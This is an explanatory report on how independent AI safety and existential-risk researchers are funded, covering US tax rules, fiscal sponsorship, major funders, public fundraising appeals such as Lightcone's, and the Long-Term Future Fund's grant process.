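# How independent researchers in AI safety and existential risk are funded: donations, grants, loans and promises of repayment

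## How money reaches a researcher without an employer

AI safety research looks for ways to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Research on existential risk studies events that could kill everyone or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. Many people in both fields draw a salary from a university, a company or a non-profit institute. Independent researchers have no salary from any institution and live on some mix of gifts, short grants, prizes, savings and borrowed money. Funders often use "independent" more broadly, for any research outside the large AI companies, including a tenured professor's. This section uses the narrower meaning because it concerns how researchers support themselves without a salary.

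A researcher's runway, the time they can keep working before the money runs out, depends on their living costs. Someone with $30,000 in the bank who spends $3,000 a month has ten months. An independent researcher in the US also has to budget for income tax, which an employer would normally withhold, and health insurance, which an employer would often arrange. Computing costs vary most from person to person. A theorist may need little beyond a laptop, while experiments on large models require rented processors or paid access to a company's systems. OpenAI, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, wrote that work needing significant computing and frontier models (the most capable current systems) is "often difficult for independent researchers to explore". It saw more room for them in conceptual and theoretical work.

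### Six kinds of money, four questions

Funders use the words "grant", "gift" and "prize" loosely, so it helps to ask the same questions about any payment: who decides whether to pay, when the money arrives, what the researcher owes if the work fails, and what happens if either side breaks a promise.

The giver of a gift decides alone and asks for nothing in return. The money usually arrives at once, and the researcher owes nothing if the work fails. A person who promises a gift and then changes their mind usually hasn't broken a contract, since US courts seldom enforce a promise made for nothing in return.

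A grant is money given for stated work. A committee, a foundation's staff or a regrantor decides whether to award it. A regrantor is a person who chooses grants at their own discretion from a budget provided by donors. The money comes before or during the work, often in instalments. A researcher who does the work in good faith and fails owes nothing, but one who spends the money on something else may have to return it. The researcher also bears counterparty risk, which here is the chance that the funder does not pay as agreed. A rarer risk is a clawback, a legal demand for the return of money already paid, which can follow a funder's bankruptcy.

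A borrower must repay a loan regardless of what the research produces, and the lender can sue if they don't. The recipient of a recoverable grant repays all or part of it only if a stated condition is met, such as the project later earning money. Conditional repayment rests on only a promise, with or without a charity involved, to repay if a stated event happens. That event need not be related to whether the research succeeds. With both recoverable grants and conditional repayment, it matters a great deal who judges whether the condition has been met.

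A prize pays for finished work that judges select. A researcher who doesn't win owes nothing, but has already paid months of rent without an income. Prizes are one form of retroactive funding, which pays for finished work based on how valuable it is judged to be. Some people have tried to shorten the wait for money with impact certificates. These are tradable claims to the credit for a piece of work, and a later funder may buy them.

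If the research fails, the funder bears the loss when the money was paid early, rather than the researcher, who bears it when the money was due later. A loan also provides money early, but the researcher must repay it even if the research fails, so loans suit people who expect some other income.

### What US law allows

US law matters most here because the largest funders are American. It allows one person to give another money, but the donor cannot deduct the gift from taxable income as a charitable contribution. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) states in *Topic no. 506, Charitable contributions* that "Gifts to individuals are not deductible." According to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions*, donors may deduct a gift to a charity that helps "needy or worthy" individuals, but not if they indicate that the gift is for a particular person.

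Donors can lose a tax deduction if they give to a charity to support a particular person, even when the paperwork gives the charity control of the money. In the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 79-81* (1979), a religious organisation expected $4,000 for each year that a student in its training programme lived on campus. Students whose parents could not pay had to find sponsors, who made their cheques out to the organisation. The pledge form stated that the trustees had sole discretion over the money. But the form also carried the student's name, the payment envelopes had a space for it, and $4,000 was about what that student's tuition, room and board cost. The IRS refused the deduction because the charity must have full control over the use of the money, and the donor must intend to benefit the charity rather than the person. If a researcher asked friends to send a charity money "for my rent", their donations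 would probably fail both requirements.

It is harder to fund a researcher from a donor-advised fund, which is an account at a charity. The donor pays in, normally takes the tax deduction then, and later advises the charity where to send the money. The United States Code, in *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), puts a 20% tax on any payment from such a fund "to any natural person". The charity owes this tax, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the payment owes another 5%, up to $10,000. On a $50,000 stipend, the charity would owe $10,000 and the manager $2,500. Funds that award grants to individuals for travel, study or similar purposes through a committee are exempt if the charity appoints every member, donors and people related to them do not control the committee, and the charity's board approves an objective selection procedure in advance. In practice, a donor cannot use such an account to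 support a particular researcher directly.

A private foundation, typically a charity that one family or company endows, can pay individuals for research if it first wins approval for its method. The IRS, in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*, lists the conditions:

- The foundation must choose people on an objective and non-discriminatory basis, from a group large enough to count as a charitable class, and the people choosing should have nothing to gain from the choice.
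- The grant must have a recognised purpose, such as producing a report or achieving a specific objective.
- The foundation must plan to collect reports on what each grantee did.
- It must submit the procedure to the IRS, on Form 8940, before it makes the grants.

According to IRS guidance to foundations, one approval also covers later programmes that the foundation runs in much the same way. Prizes and loans for charitable purposes count as grants under these rules too. A rejection can also affect a researcher who already has a grant. In a 1981 ruling summarised by the IRS, a foundation asked the IRS to approve its grant-making procedure, heard nothing for 45 days and treated the silence as consent, as the regulations allowed. The IRS later rejected the procedure. The remaining instalments of grants already awarded were not subject to the penalty tax, but any renewals of those grants were.

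A foundation can avoid this procedure by funding another organisation that chooses the researcher. The foundation may have reason to expect that certain people will benefit, as long as it names no recipient and has no written or oral agreement that lets it direct the choice.

That other organisation is usually a public charity, which draws on many donors and is not subject to the advance-approval rule. The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 56-304* (1956) lets charities pay individuals if the payments serve the charity's purpose and it keeps adequate records. The records show who received the money, how much, why, how the charity chose them, and any relationship between the recipient and the charity's officers or large donors. A public charity is well suited to making the final payment to a researcher because it can take money from ordinary donors, donor-advised funds and foundations, and can pay individuals.

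### Fiscal sponsors

A researcher who has supporters but no charity can ask an existing registered charity to act as fiscal sponsor, which means receiving tax-deductible donations and passing the money to a person or project without charitable status. According to Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025), the two sides first sign an agreement on fees, reporting and how the arrangement ends. Donors then give to the sponsor, which takes its fee, holds the rest and releases it on the agreed terms. The guide's examples are projects such as a community garden or an art therapy programme, so a lone researcher would have to present the research as a project with a charitable purpose.

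Two forms of fiscal sponsorship are common. Under Model A, the project becomes part of the sponsor, and its workers legally become the sponsor's employees. The sponsor provides payroll and accounting, and sometimes help with insurance, for a fee of generally 10–15%. The sponsor's board can overrule the researcher. The project's money also belongs to the sponsor, so the project can lose its funds if the sponsor gets into financial trouble. Under Model C, the project stays separate and the sponsor makes grants to it, usually for a fee of 4–9%. Some Model C sponsors reimburse expenses instead of paying in advance, which is difficult for researchers with little cash on hand.

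These fees are in line with what other fiscal sponsors charge. In May 2024 data on 376 sponsors from the Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Directory facts*, 96% charged a percentage of revenue, most commonly 5–10%, which is $3,000 to $6,000 on a gift of $60,000. Of the same sponsors, 63% offered Model C.

Sponsorship complies with the 1979 ruling only if the sponsor actually controls the money. A sponsor that fails to supervise a project can lose its own tax-exempt status if the project spends money on something non-charitable, so careful sponsors ask questions and sometimes refuse. The IRS has quoted to its staff John A. Edie's 1989 warning, "A Trap for the Unwary", against the belief that donors can "launder" a forbidden gift through a convenient charity.

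### What the recipient owes in tax

A grant usually counts as income for the researcher, even when the donor can deduct it. In *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants*, the IRS defines a fellowship grant as money that helps an individual pursue study or research, and limits tax-free treatment to degree candidates. Anyone else generally owes tax on the entire amount, according to Gettysburg College's tax guide.

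An IRS fact sheet says that money from a crowdfunding appeal may be an untaxed gift if contributors act from "detached and disinterested generosity" and expect nothing back. The answer depends on all the facts, as the Journal of Accountancy (2024) also stressed in its report on the fact sheet. A researcher whose supporters expect monthly research reports in return would have a weaker case for calling the money a gift. *The Service's Overgenerous Tax Treatment of Crowdfunding*, a law review article, argues that the IRS is already too lenient and that even GoFundMe donations should count as income. Loans that the recipient must repay are not income, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Money raised through crowdfunding may be taxable*. Money that a researcher must repay only if some uncertain event happens doesn't fit neatly into either category, and a recipient would want advice before treating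 it as a loan.

These rules partly cancel out. Suppose a donor who itemises deductions pays 24% tax on the top slice of income and is willing to give up $7,600 after tax. With a direct gift, the researcher receives $7,600, perhaps untaxed. Through a fiscal sponsor, the donor can give $10,000 at the same net cost. A 7% fee leaves $9,300, and if tax then takes a fifth of that, the researcher keeps $7,440. These rates are illustrative, and a donor in a higher bracket would do better giving through the sponsor. Still, for someone of ordinary means helping one researcher, the deduction may not be worth the trouble. Giving through a charity matters far more for money already in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, where paying an individual directly is slow or impossible.

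### How much money there is, and who can ask for it

Such places hold a great deal of money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these figures as of 1 November 2026. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, is one of the funders listed.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Way in for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409M | $1B | Calls for particular programmes |
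| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Occasional calls, none open |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Email; most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | No unsolicited requests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | General application |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | General application |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | No application |
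| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Occasional calls, none open |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | General application |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | General application |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | General application |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | General application |

Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses. Some money appears twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot, which then makes its own grants. Coefficient's $1 billion is its allocation to catastrophic risks generally, and its public database omits some large AI grants. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate, and the foundation had not published a list of its AI grantees. The 2025 figure in the last row is for the Long-Term Future Fund, which the Transformative AI Fund replaced in August 2026.

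With those cautions, the expected column totals about $1.85 billion. The six funders with a general application account for about $142 million, or under 8%. That share slightly understates access, because Coefficient also has open calls and a general form for field-building work. But most of the $142 million goes through Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main 2026 round recommended 115 grants to 114 organisations.

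The largest grants to organisations are far bigger than those to individuals. Coefficient gave Resolution $160 million in a grant announced in July 2026, and gave Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began funding individuals and new projects at scale in 2026. By November it had made 1,181 "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000 and 95 "career transition grants" averaging about $59,500, the latter for people moving into full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. These grants totalled $9.15 million, roughly a seventeenth of the Resolution grant. In September 2026 Coefficient handed its own career transition programme to BlueDot, so individuals who would once have applied to Coefficient, the largest funder, now apply to a much smaller one.

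Other programmes exclude unaffiliated people by their terms. The Mercor AI Safety Fund, which the data company Mercor announced in September 2026 with $5 million, pays only the researcher's institution. AI Forge, a US government programme, takes proposals from US universities. The research non-profit FAR.AI offers support to "academics and independent researchers", according to its page *Grantmaking*, but considers only people nominated by established experts. All four grantees it lists work at universities. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up together, gave its first awards to "solicited grantees", meaning those it had approached, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*.

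The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. It could also provide cloud computing and model access, which independent researchers tend to lack. Applications have closed, and the institute thinks a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to run further "academic" grant programmes.

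A few funders look for researchers without an employer. The GTR AI Safety Fund, which the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September 2026, accepts individuals at any career stage, who apply with a short proposal and a CV. ILIAD, a funder of foundational alignment research, accepts researchers from outside the usual academic paths, but Manifund found no published grant sizes. Competition for open funding can be strong. In mid-2026, grantmaking.ai, an initiative housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for an open round and distributed $1 million among 33 projects. The average grant was $30,303, which would last about ten months at $3,000 a month, before tax.

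## Asking donors directly: public appeals by individuals and by Lightcone

Researchers can also bypass grantmaking funds and ask the public for donations. Nobody has to nominate them, and they need a charity only if their donors want a tax deduction. But they have to persuade strangers, most of whom know less about the field than a grantmaker does and will spend less time learning about it.

### Two requests for a month's pay

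During the COVID-19 pandemic, a mathematician asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about doing as much good as possible with money and careers, whether funding his AI safety research would be a good donation. He offered to work ten hours a week for a month in return for €350, or two, three or four times that. This is about €8 an hour.

He acknowledged that he could cover his basic needs and had decent prospects of paid work. A gift would let him spend more hours on AI safety papers and fewer on pure mathematics, and he asked donors to judge it on that basis. That was the right comparison, since he would have been doing research anyway. Later in the appeal, however, he wrote that he needed more financial stability before he could put more time into AI safety, which makes his need for the money sound greater.

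A donor would have had more trouble judging the quality of the work. He listed a doctorate, two research posts in Germany and peer-reviewed papers in pure mathematics, but also unreviewed claims, including a solution to one of the best-known open problems in computer science. He warned readers that such claims usually turn out to be wrong, and mentioned that an AI safety institute had declined to fund one of his projects. He didn't describe the paper that the €350 would help him write, so a donor would have struggled to tell afterwards whether the donation had achieved its purpose.

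The post drew three comments, none of them about the research. A moderator said that posts like this one would come off the front page unless they discussed something besides the author's need for funding. The mathematician accepted this and added that a similar request by someone else was stronger than his. The moderator replied that such posts were welcome on the site but didn't belong at the top of the homepage. Nobody in the thread offered money or asked to see a paper, though donors may have written to the mathematician privately.

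A historian of ideas made a more specific request on Manifund. He asked for $5,000 to spend one month away from teaching and other projects, writing an application for a two- to three-year study of how people came to think of AI as an existential risk. Because he had these other commitments, he was not fully independent in the sense used here. He named the funders he would apply to, including Coefficient Giving and the European Research Council, and said he would revise the application and try again if they turned him down.

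His donors would be paying for a chance at a much larger grant, and specialists would examine the full plan before anyone funded it. He also disclosed two earlier grants, one of which had partly paid for a Stanford course he designed on the same subject. When a reader asked whether the course materials were available, he posted a draft syllabus, which later donors could read. His price was higher than the mathematician's, whose rate implied about €1,400 for a full-time month, but donors could see what his month of work was supposed to produce.

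### Lightcone's appeal for 2026

Lightcone Infrastructure is a charity in Berkeley, California. It runs LessWrong, a forum where people discuss much of the thinking on AI risk, and Lighthaven, a conference campus. Oliver Habryka, who leads Lightcone, posted its appeal, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, on 13 December 2025 under the username habryka. Lightcone has salaried staff and a mortgage, so its case differs from a lone researcher's, but the appeal is useful here because it uses nearly every fundraising method an individual might copy and includes the numbers.

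Habryka began from the previous year's accounts. In 2025 Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. About $1 million of it was a late interest payment that would not recur, which left roughly $2 million to find for 2026. He hoped to raise $3 million, and he set out what would happen at lower levels:

| Amount raised | Consequence, according to Lightcone |
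|---|---|
| Under $1.4 million | It expects to shut down and start selling Lighthaven, unless donors make firm commitments for later |
| $1.4 million | It survives by borrowing against a neighbouring property |
| $2 million | It continues as before, with at least one more major project and one or two hires |
| More than $2 million | It can try out new staff, pay more contractors and build a reserve |

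A budget laid out like this lets donors see what additional donations would pay for and dispute it, as several did.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations, up to $325,000 in total. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but the donor behind the fund was holding back half of the fund's support to recover an advance for a legal settlement with the bankrupt exchange FTX. Habryka included the match in the appeal's progress bar. If it also counted towards his thresholds, donors themselves had to give about $1.24 million to prevent closure and $1.78 million to keep everything running.

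The donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in early June 2026 and $1,458,355 from 69 supporters by late August. The August total is 73% of the $2 million goal and just above the amount Lightcone needs to survive. The page doesn't make clear whether the total includes the match or gifts sent by other routes. Habryka counted about 600 donors in the previous campaign, so the 69 are probably not all of this campaign's donors. If the total covers only direct gifts, the match would add about $182,000 and bring it to $1.64 million.

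### Whether matching works

Karlan and List tested donation matching in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (2007) by writing to more than 50,000 previous donors to a non-profit organisation. Some letters included an offer to add $1, $2 or $3 for every dollar donated, while a control group received no offer. The offer increased both the share of people who gave and the money raised per letter. Offering $3 worked no better than offering $1.

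The match's effect varied widely between states. According to *Effect of Matching Ratios on Charitable Giving in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL, the match raised revenue per letter by 55% in states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004 and had little effect in other states.

In a later experiment, *Small matches and charitable giving*, Karlan, List and Shafir (2011) wrote to nearly 20,000 previous donors and offered some a matching dollar for every dollar given, and others a matching dollar for every three. They found only weak evidence that either offer worked. Across the whole sample, the match increased giving only after its deadline had passed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors were responding to the price. Active supporters tended to respond well, while people who had stopped giving either ignored the offer or gave less.

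Lightcone's match was one dollar for every eight donated, far smaller than any of these. The experiments give little reason to think it persuaded many people, though it may have encouraged regular supporters. The results apply even less well to a researcher making a first appeal, because the appeals in both studies went to past donors of an established charity, and the researcher has none. The researcher's first donors are likely to be friends and colleagues, who already have an opinion of the work, and a small match won't change it.

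Whether a match is honest depends on what would have happened to the money otherwise. If the matching funder would have given the same sum anyway, a donor who believes the match doubled their gift is mistaken. Even a real match can run out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns about advanced AI, raised $1.8 million from donors in its December 2025 campaign, and the SFF matched the first $1.6 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) credits a late rush of donations with securing the full match. But gifts exceeded the limit by about $200,000, so many individual donors could have given nothing without reducing the match.

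Lightcone's smaller match was more honest in this respect. According to the donation page's figures, gifts fell well short of the $2.6 million limit, so each one brought in an extra eighth. But donors couldn't know how much the SFF would have given Lightcone without a campaign, or which other charity would have received the $125 added to a $1,000 gift. The SFF also matched some gifts that the offer had not influenced. The Effective Altruism Forum post *my 2025 donations so far* describes a $100,000 gift to Lightcone whose donor learned only afterwards that the SFF would match it.

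### Deadlines, minimums and warnings of closure

Donations can cluster around a deadline. MIRI received $514,853 before 25 December and $1,287,584 from that day on, including $582,427 on 31 December, so 71% of the money came in the last week and almost a third on the last day. The US tax year also ends on 31 December, so some donors would probably have given then without a campaign. The SFF kept its match for Lightcone open until the end of March 2026, and Lightcone's public total grew by only $1,200 between early June and late August. An individual who lives on year-end gifts has to make them last until the following December. One Lightcone donor recommended monthly gifts instead, because a charity can plan around them.

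A minimum threshold addresses a different worry, that a donor will give $500 to a project that then fails because it can't raise the rest. Arkose, an organisation that introduces experienced machine learning researchers to AI safety, needed $200,000 to run for another year. It asked people how much they could give and promised to request the money only if the offers added up to enough. A reader suggested Manifund, which he believed refunded donors when a project missed its minimum. A researcher could do the same, collecting money only if pledges reach the $18,000 needed for six months of work, and taking a job if they fall short.

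Arkose originally announced in its title that it was closing, but changed the title after a reader pointed out that this sounded like a settled decision when the organisation was still trying to avoid it. Lightcone had a similar but milder problem. Its progress bar placed the first goal at $1 million, although it needed $1.4 million to survive, and two readers said they had mistaken the first figure for the second. Habryka replied that $1.4 million was not a natural milestone, since reaching it would still mean major cuts, and that people might fixate on it. Donors who believe the organisation is already safe have less reason to give, and one of the readers thought the lower mark could hurt Lightcone's chances of reaching $1.4 million.

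Lightcone's warning was probably sincere, but donors could not test it except by letting Lightcone fail. Habryka reported less than a month of money in the bank, a factual claim that could be exposed if it were false. The threat to close is harder to assess because it partly describes a choice. He wrote that he didn't expect to be willing to run LessWrong on a much smaller budget in the long run, and someone else might have been. Lightcone had also missed its target the year before, raising just over $2 million of the $3 million it sought, and carried on. But two grants in the middle of the year had filled the gap, and Habryka thought one of the funders was unlikely to give again.

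Charities can raise money without this kind of pressure. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* sought $3.9 million for a research group on the transition to very advanced AI. It disclosed that the group's basic budget was covered until mid-December 2026, so donors knew they were paying for expansion. An individual who isn't about to run out of money can be equally open, as the mathematician was, but doing so removes the strongest reason for readers to donate immediately.

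### Who sees an appeal, and who checks it

Organisations that already have an audience are best placed to attract attention to an appeal. Lightcone's appeal appeared on the front page of the forum it runs, while the mathematician's request lost its place on another site. Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog, then passed Lightcone's appeal on to its readers in *Open Thread 413*. Lightcone could also offer a T-shirt for gifts above $1,000, a plaque above $2,000 and a named structure on its campus above $20,000. Habryka wrote more than 13,000 words to make Lightcone's case. A researcher without staff would have to take time away from research to make an appeal on that scale.

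Named endorsers let small donors rely on the judgement of people who know more. Lightcone Infrastructure listed 13 individuals who had given or strongly recommended giving. At least three of them had worked on projects that Habryka cited among Lightcone's achievements. Scott Alexander had worked on AI 2027, a widely read forecast that Lightcone presented online, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares had written a book whose website Lightcone built. These people know Lightcone's work at first hand, but they have also benefited from it. One reviewer, who ranked Lightcone first, disclosed that he sat on the board of its former parent organisation.

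Donors have few other ways to check. Habryka claimed about 30% of the credit for AI 2027 on Lightcone's behalf, while the AI 2027 team put Lightcone's share closer to 15%. Someone deciding whether to give $200 is unlikely to be able to settle a twofold disagreement between close collaborators. Survey results also need careful reading. Arkose reported that 79% of respondents thought its calls had sped up their move into AI safety, but only about half of the people it called responded. This means roughly 40% of everyone it called reported a speed-up, and the views of those who didn't respond are unknown.

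Publishing reasons lets other people do some of this checking. Small donors would not normally see a professional's doubts about a grantee, but Lightcone reprinted an assessment by Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone. Rose thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. He also guessed that the value of extra money was falling faster there than at many other grantees, perhaps three to ten times faster, though he called the number "very made-up". He warned that the surveys behind his view mostly reached people such projects had helped.

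Other readers volunteered criticism. One calculated that the previous year's salaries came to about $230,000 per person and suggested halving them. Habryka says his policy is to pay staff about 70% of what they could earn in industry. Another reader thought LessWrong could run on a tenth of the money, and Habryka answered that cheap forum software without moderation would not produce the same site. A donor who had given $100,000 the year before said publicly that they would not do so again, mainly because several of the new projects did not appeal to them. Lightcone also included a summary of a critic's case against donating.

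This scrutiny is a good answer to the complaint that nobody checks public appeals, but it works mainly for well-known organisations. Hundreds of people had used LessWrong or Lighthaven and could comment from experience. The mathematician also published his reasons, but nobody examined them. An unknown researcher who wants scrutiny probably has to ask for it, for example by getting a former supervisor to comment under the appeal.

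That comment could also explain why no professional funder has paid. The mathematician gave no reason for the refusal he mentioned. Arkose wrote that several funders had found it just short of their standard. Habryka blamed the political and reputational constraints that Lightcone's former funders faced. Rose's account partly supports him, since Rose described a donor withdrawing from the area and mentioned no verdict on Lightcone. When an AI safety training programme appealed for money, one sceptic put the chance that funders had a good reason to refuse at more than 30%. A former participant, who had given €5,000, answered that the programme had started a research project that was still going two years later. Donors with that kind of direct experience are the best equipped to decide whether to give despite a committee's refusal.

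### Waiting for someone else to pay

People benefit from public research they value whether or not they help fund it, so each has a reason to let others pay. Lightcone's donors discussed this openly. One decided to give $1,000 after noticing, and disliking, his hope that someone else would give enough to make his own contribution unnecessary. Another gave $3,000 after asking what amount would keep the forum reasonably well funded if all its users followed the same rule. A third reader asked how likely it was that a few newly rich employees of the AI company Anthropic would soon cover most of the budget. Habryka replied that he did not want people at the leading AI companies to provide more than about 40% to 50% of the budget.

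Donors who wait sometimes find that the recipient is secure without their help. Soon after its December campaign, MIRI received $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, about seven times what its other supporters had just given. But small donors could not have known in December that these gifts were coming, and an individual researcher has much less reason to expect anything similar. Delay also makes a donation less valuable to the recipient. Habryka valued money a year later at roughly 15% to 20% less than money now, and he had learned not to rely on people who planned to give more once their investments had grown.

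Appeals to fairness can also reach people who should keep their money. One commenter credited LessWrong and Lighthaven with much of their career and felt that giving less than $1,000 would be freeloading. They had taken a large pay cut to work at a research non-profit and just paid for a cross-country move and a five-figure medical bill. Habryka advised them to give a symbolic amount and build up their savings first.

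## Applying to a committee: the Long-Term Future Fund, 2017 to 2026

A researcher who applies to a fund has to persuade a few people who know the field, and can tell them things that wouldn't belong in a public appeal. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports people trying to do as much good as they can, started the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) in 2017. The LTFF was one of the first funders to make small grants to individuals working on AI risk. It pooled donations and spent them on work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects, which in its later years mostly meant AI safety. It made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million before it closed in August 2026, according to EA Funds, the grantmaking programme it belonged to.

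### From the form to the payment

For its first few years, the Long-Term Future Fund reviewed applications in rounds. In December 2020 it had five managers, all volunteers, who chose among roughly 50 applications three times a year. In 2021 it began accepting applications at any time. Applicants described their project and submitted a budget. They could ask for anonymity and could let the fund share their application with other funders.

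The chair assigned each application to one manager, who might interview the applicant, read earlier work, contact references or consult an outside expert. The Long-Term Future Fund told donors in 2023 that this manager then scored the application from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. The fund approved a grant if the average was above a threshold, which rose as money became scarce, from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and to 2.9 in July 2023. An application scored 4 by one manager and 1.5 by another, for an average of 2.75, would have earned a grant in June 2023 but not in September.

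Asya Bergal, who became chair in February 2021, wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) that only one manager looked at most applications, with Bergal herself as a second reader.

Managers settled some disagreements by a vote. *May 2023 to March 2024*, a payout report by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, describes a $99,330 grant to an organisation that maintains AI safety websites. One manager strongly supported the grant and two others who looked closely doubted that it met the fund's standard, but the vote passed. The fund leaned towards making a grant when one manager was very excited and the rest were neutral. Its managers expected a few grants to produce most of the value, and thought one person's enthusiasm was a better way to identify those grants than general approval. This policy helps researchers with unusual ideas if their applications reach a manager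 who is excited by them.

To set a stipend, the manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work in the same place and compared 70% of that with the amount requested. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If they were far apart, the manager considered changing the amount, more often down than up, so an applicant who asked for too little would probably be underpaid.

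By this method, someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would receive about $105,000. But Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers and the head of Lightcone, thought self-employed people needed 20–40% more than employees to cover costs that employers normally bear. By his estimate, the $105,000 would be worth about as much as a salary of $75,000 to $87,500. One reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead. Another answered that professors also get prestige and tenure, while the fund could offer only money.

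Because charities are limited in what they can fund, a private donor was sometimes asked to pay instead. In late 2021 a manager wanted to give John Wentworth, an experienced AI safety researcher, $50,000 for six months of general research. As a charity, the fund might not have been able to support such open-ended work, so it recommended the grant to a private donor, according to *December 2021* by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. It did the same with $60,000 for someone else's "independent study", because the public benefit of such work can be hard to prove. The fund intended to make grants like Wentworth's itself in future, but a charity could more easily fund an applicant who promised a specific paper.

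Managers used to publish their reasons for each grant, after showing the text to the grantee. The fund made public reports optional in 2021, and Bergal later stopped requiring managers to write detailed ones because they were overwhelmed with applications. She accepted that donors would learn less so that the fund could make more grants. Of the 141 grantees in the 2023–24 report, 25 asked for anonymity and another 13 wanted no public report. In 2023 the fund had no public figures on what people did after it paid for their training, although its managers had made some informal checks. They examined a researcher's results more closely when the researcher applied for more money.

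### What the fund paid for

Joe Collman, an independent researcher, received $35,000 in 2021 after earlier grants in 2019 and 2020. He studied amplification, a family of methods in which people use AI systems to help supervise AI systems they couldn't check alone. Adam Gleave, the manager responsible, gave his reasons in *July 2021*, a report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues. Collman had found a new problem with debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges the result. Gleave was glad of the finding, but thought debate faced more pressing difficulties. Collman also had a promising idea for improving debate, but Gleave couldn't fully assess it without a detailed write-up.

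Gleave would normally have expected someone funded for several years to have a record of successful projects. He gave Collman the benefit of the doubt because work on high-risk problems may not produce results quickly, but said he would put more weight on concrete output if Collman applied again.

Another researcher, Logan Smith, received $40,000 every six months for two years, or about $160,000 in total. Smith's team used sparse autoencoders, which separate the internal activity of a language model into patterns that people can interpret. Linchuan Zhang, a fund manager, thought that this work and similar research at the AI company Anthropic were among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly objected that Anthropic's work was much more valuable, because only Anthropic had produced enough evidence for others to build on. Zhang found the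 objection plausible but not overwhelmingly convincing, and admitted lacking the expertise to settle it.

Some grants paid for a quick test of an idea. In late 2021 the fund gave $14,125 to a researcher using the pseudonym Gurkenglas for three months' work on a tool to show what different parts of a neural network do. Gleave found the approach speculative but interesting enough to fund, and worth funding further if the results showed promise.

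### How many people it could support

An applicant's chances depended heavily on the year. In the table below, the 2020 figures come from Bergal and the 2025 figures from Manifund. The others come from the fund's payout reports, including *April 2023* by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues. The fund usually excluded desk rejections, which managers make without a full review, from its acceptance rate.

| Period | Grants | Amount | Acceptance rate without desk rejections | Acceptance rate for all applications |
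|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3M | no figure | 16% |
| Late 2021 | 34 | $2.1M | 54% | no figure |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2M | 50% | 37% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4M | 24% | 19% |
| 2025 | 20 | $1.2M | no figure | no figure |

Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Between those dates, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founders had been major donors to this kind of work, so there was less money for a growing number of applicants. The fund adopted a higher standard at the end of 2022, and calculated that 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would not have met it.

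Manifund estimates that the fund gave $5–6 million a year through 2024. That is about right for 2023–24, but the fund gave about $9.1 million in the year to March 2023 and far less in 2020. The $1.2 million for 2025 comes from a public database that omits some private grants and sometimes adds entries late, so the true figure may be higher. Even so, missing entries probably don't explain such a large fall.

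In 2024 the fund estimated that $1 million would pay for roughly ten person-years of work, at a typical stipend of $100,000 a year. Donors covered the fund's running costs separately, so the whole million could go to grantees. Half could support five to ten people in training or changing careers, and the other half could support two to five established researchers working full-time. The fund considered this close to the minimum for doing its job.

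At $100,000 per person per year, the fund's grants in the year to March 2023 would have paid for about 91 person-years of work, and the $1.2 million recorded for 2025 would have paid for 12. The real totals were probably lower, because some of the money went to organisations, events and equipment. The average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600, enough to pay one person for about four months at that rate.

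### Working from one grant to the next

A researcher living on grants of a few months has to keep reapplying, each time well before the money runs out. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund's median response time was 29 days. The mean over its whole history was 54 days, because a few applicants waited a very long time. Someone who allows 54 days for a reply has to reapply about four months into a six-month grant, or about five weeks into a three-month one. They may have little to show by then, which favours projects that produce something presentable early.

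Some applicants waited much longer. In 2023 the fund was unsure how much it could raise, so it put on hold roughly the weakest 40% of the grants that met its standard. A manager apologised after one person, who had applied in late April, wrote publicly that they had emailed twice over four months and heard nothing.

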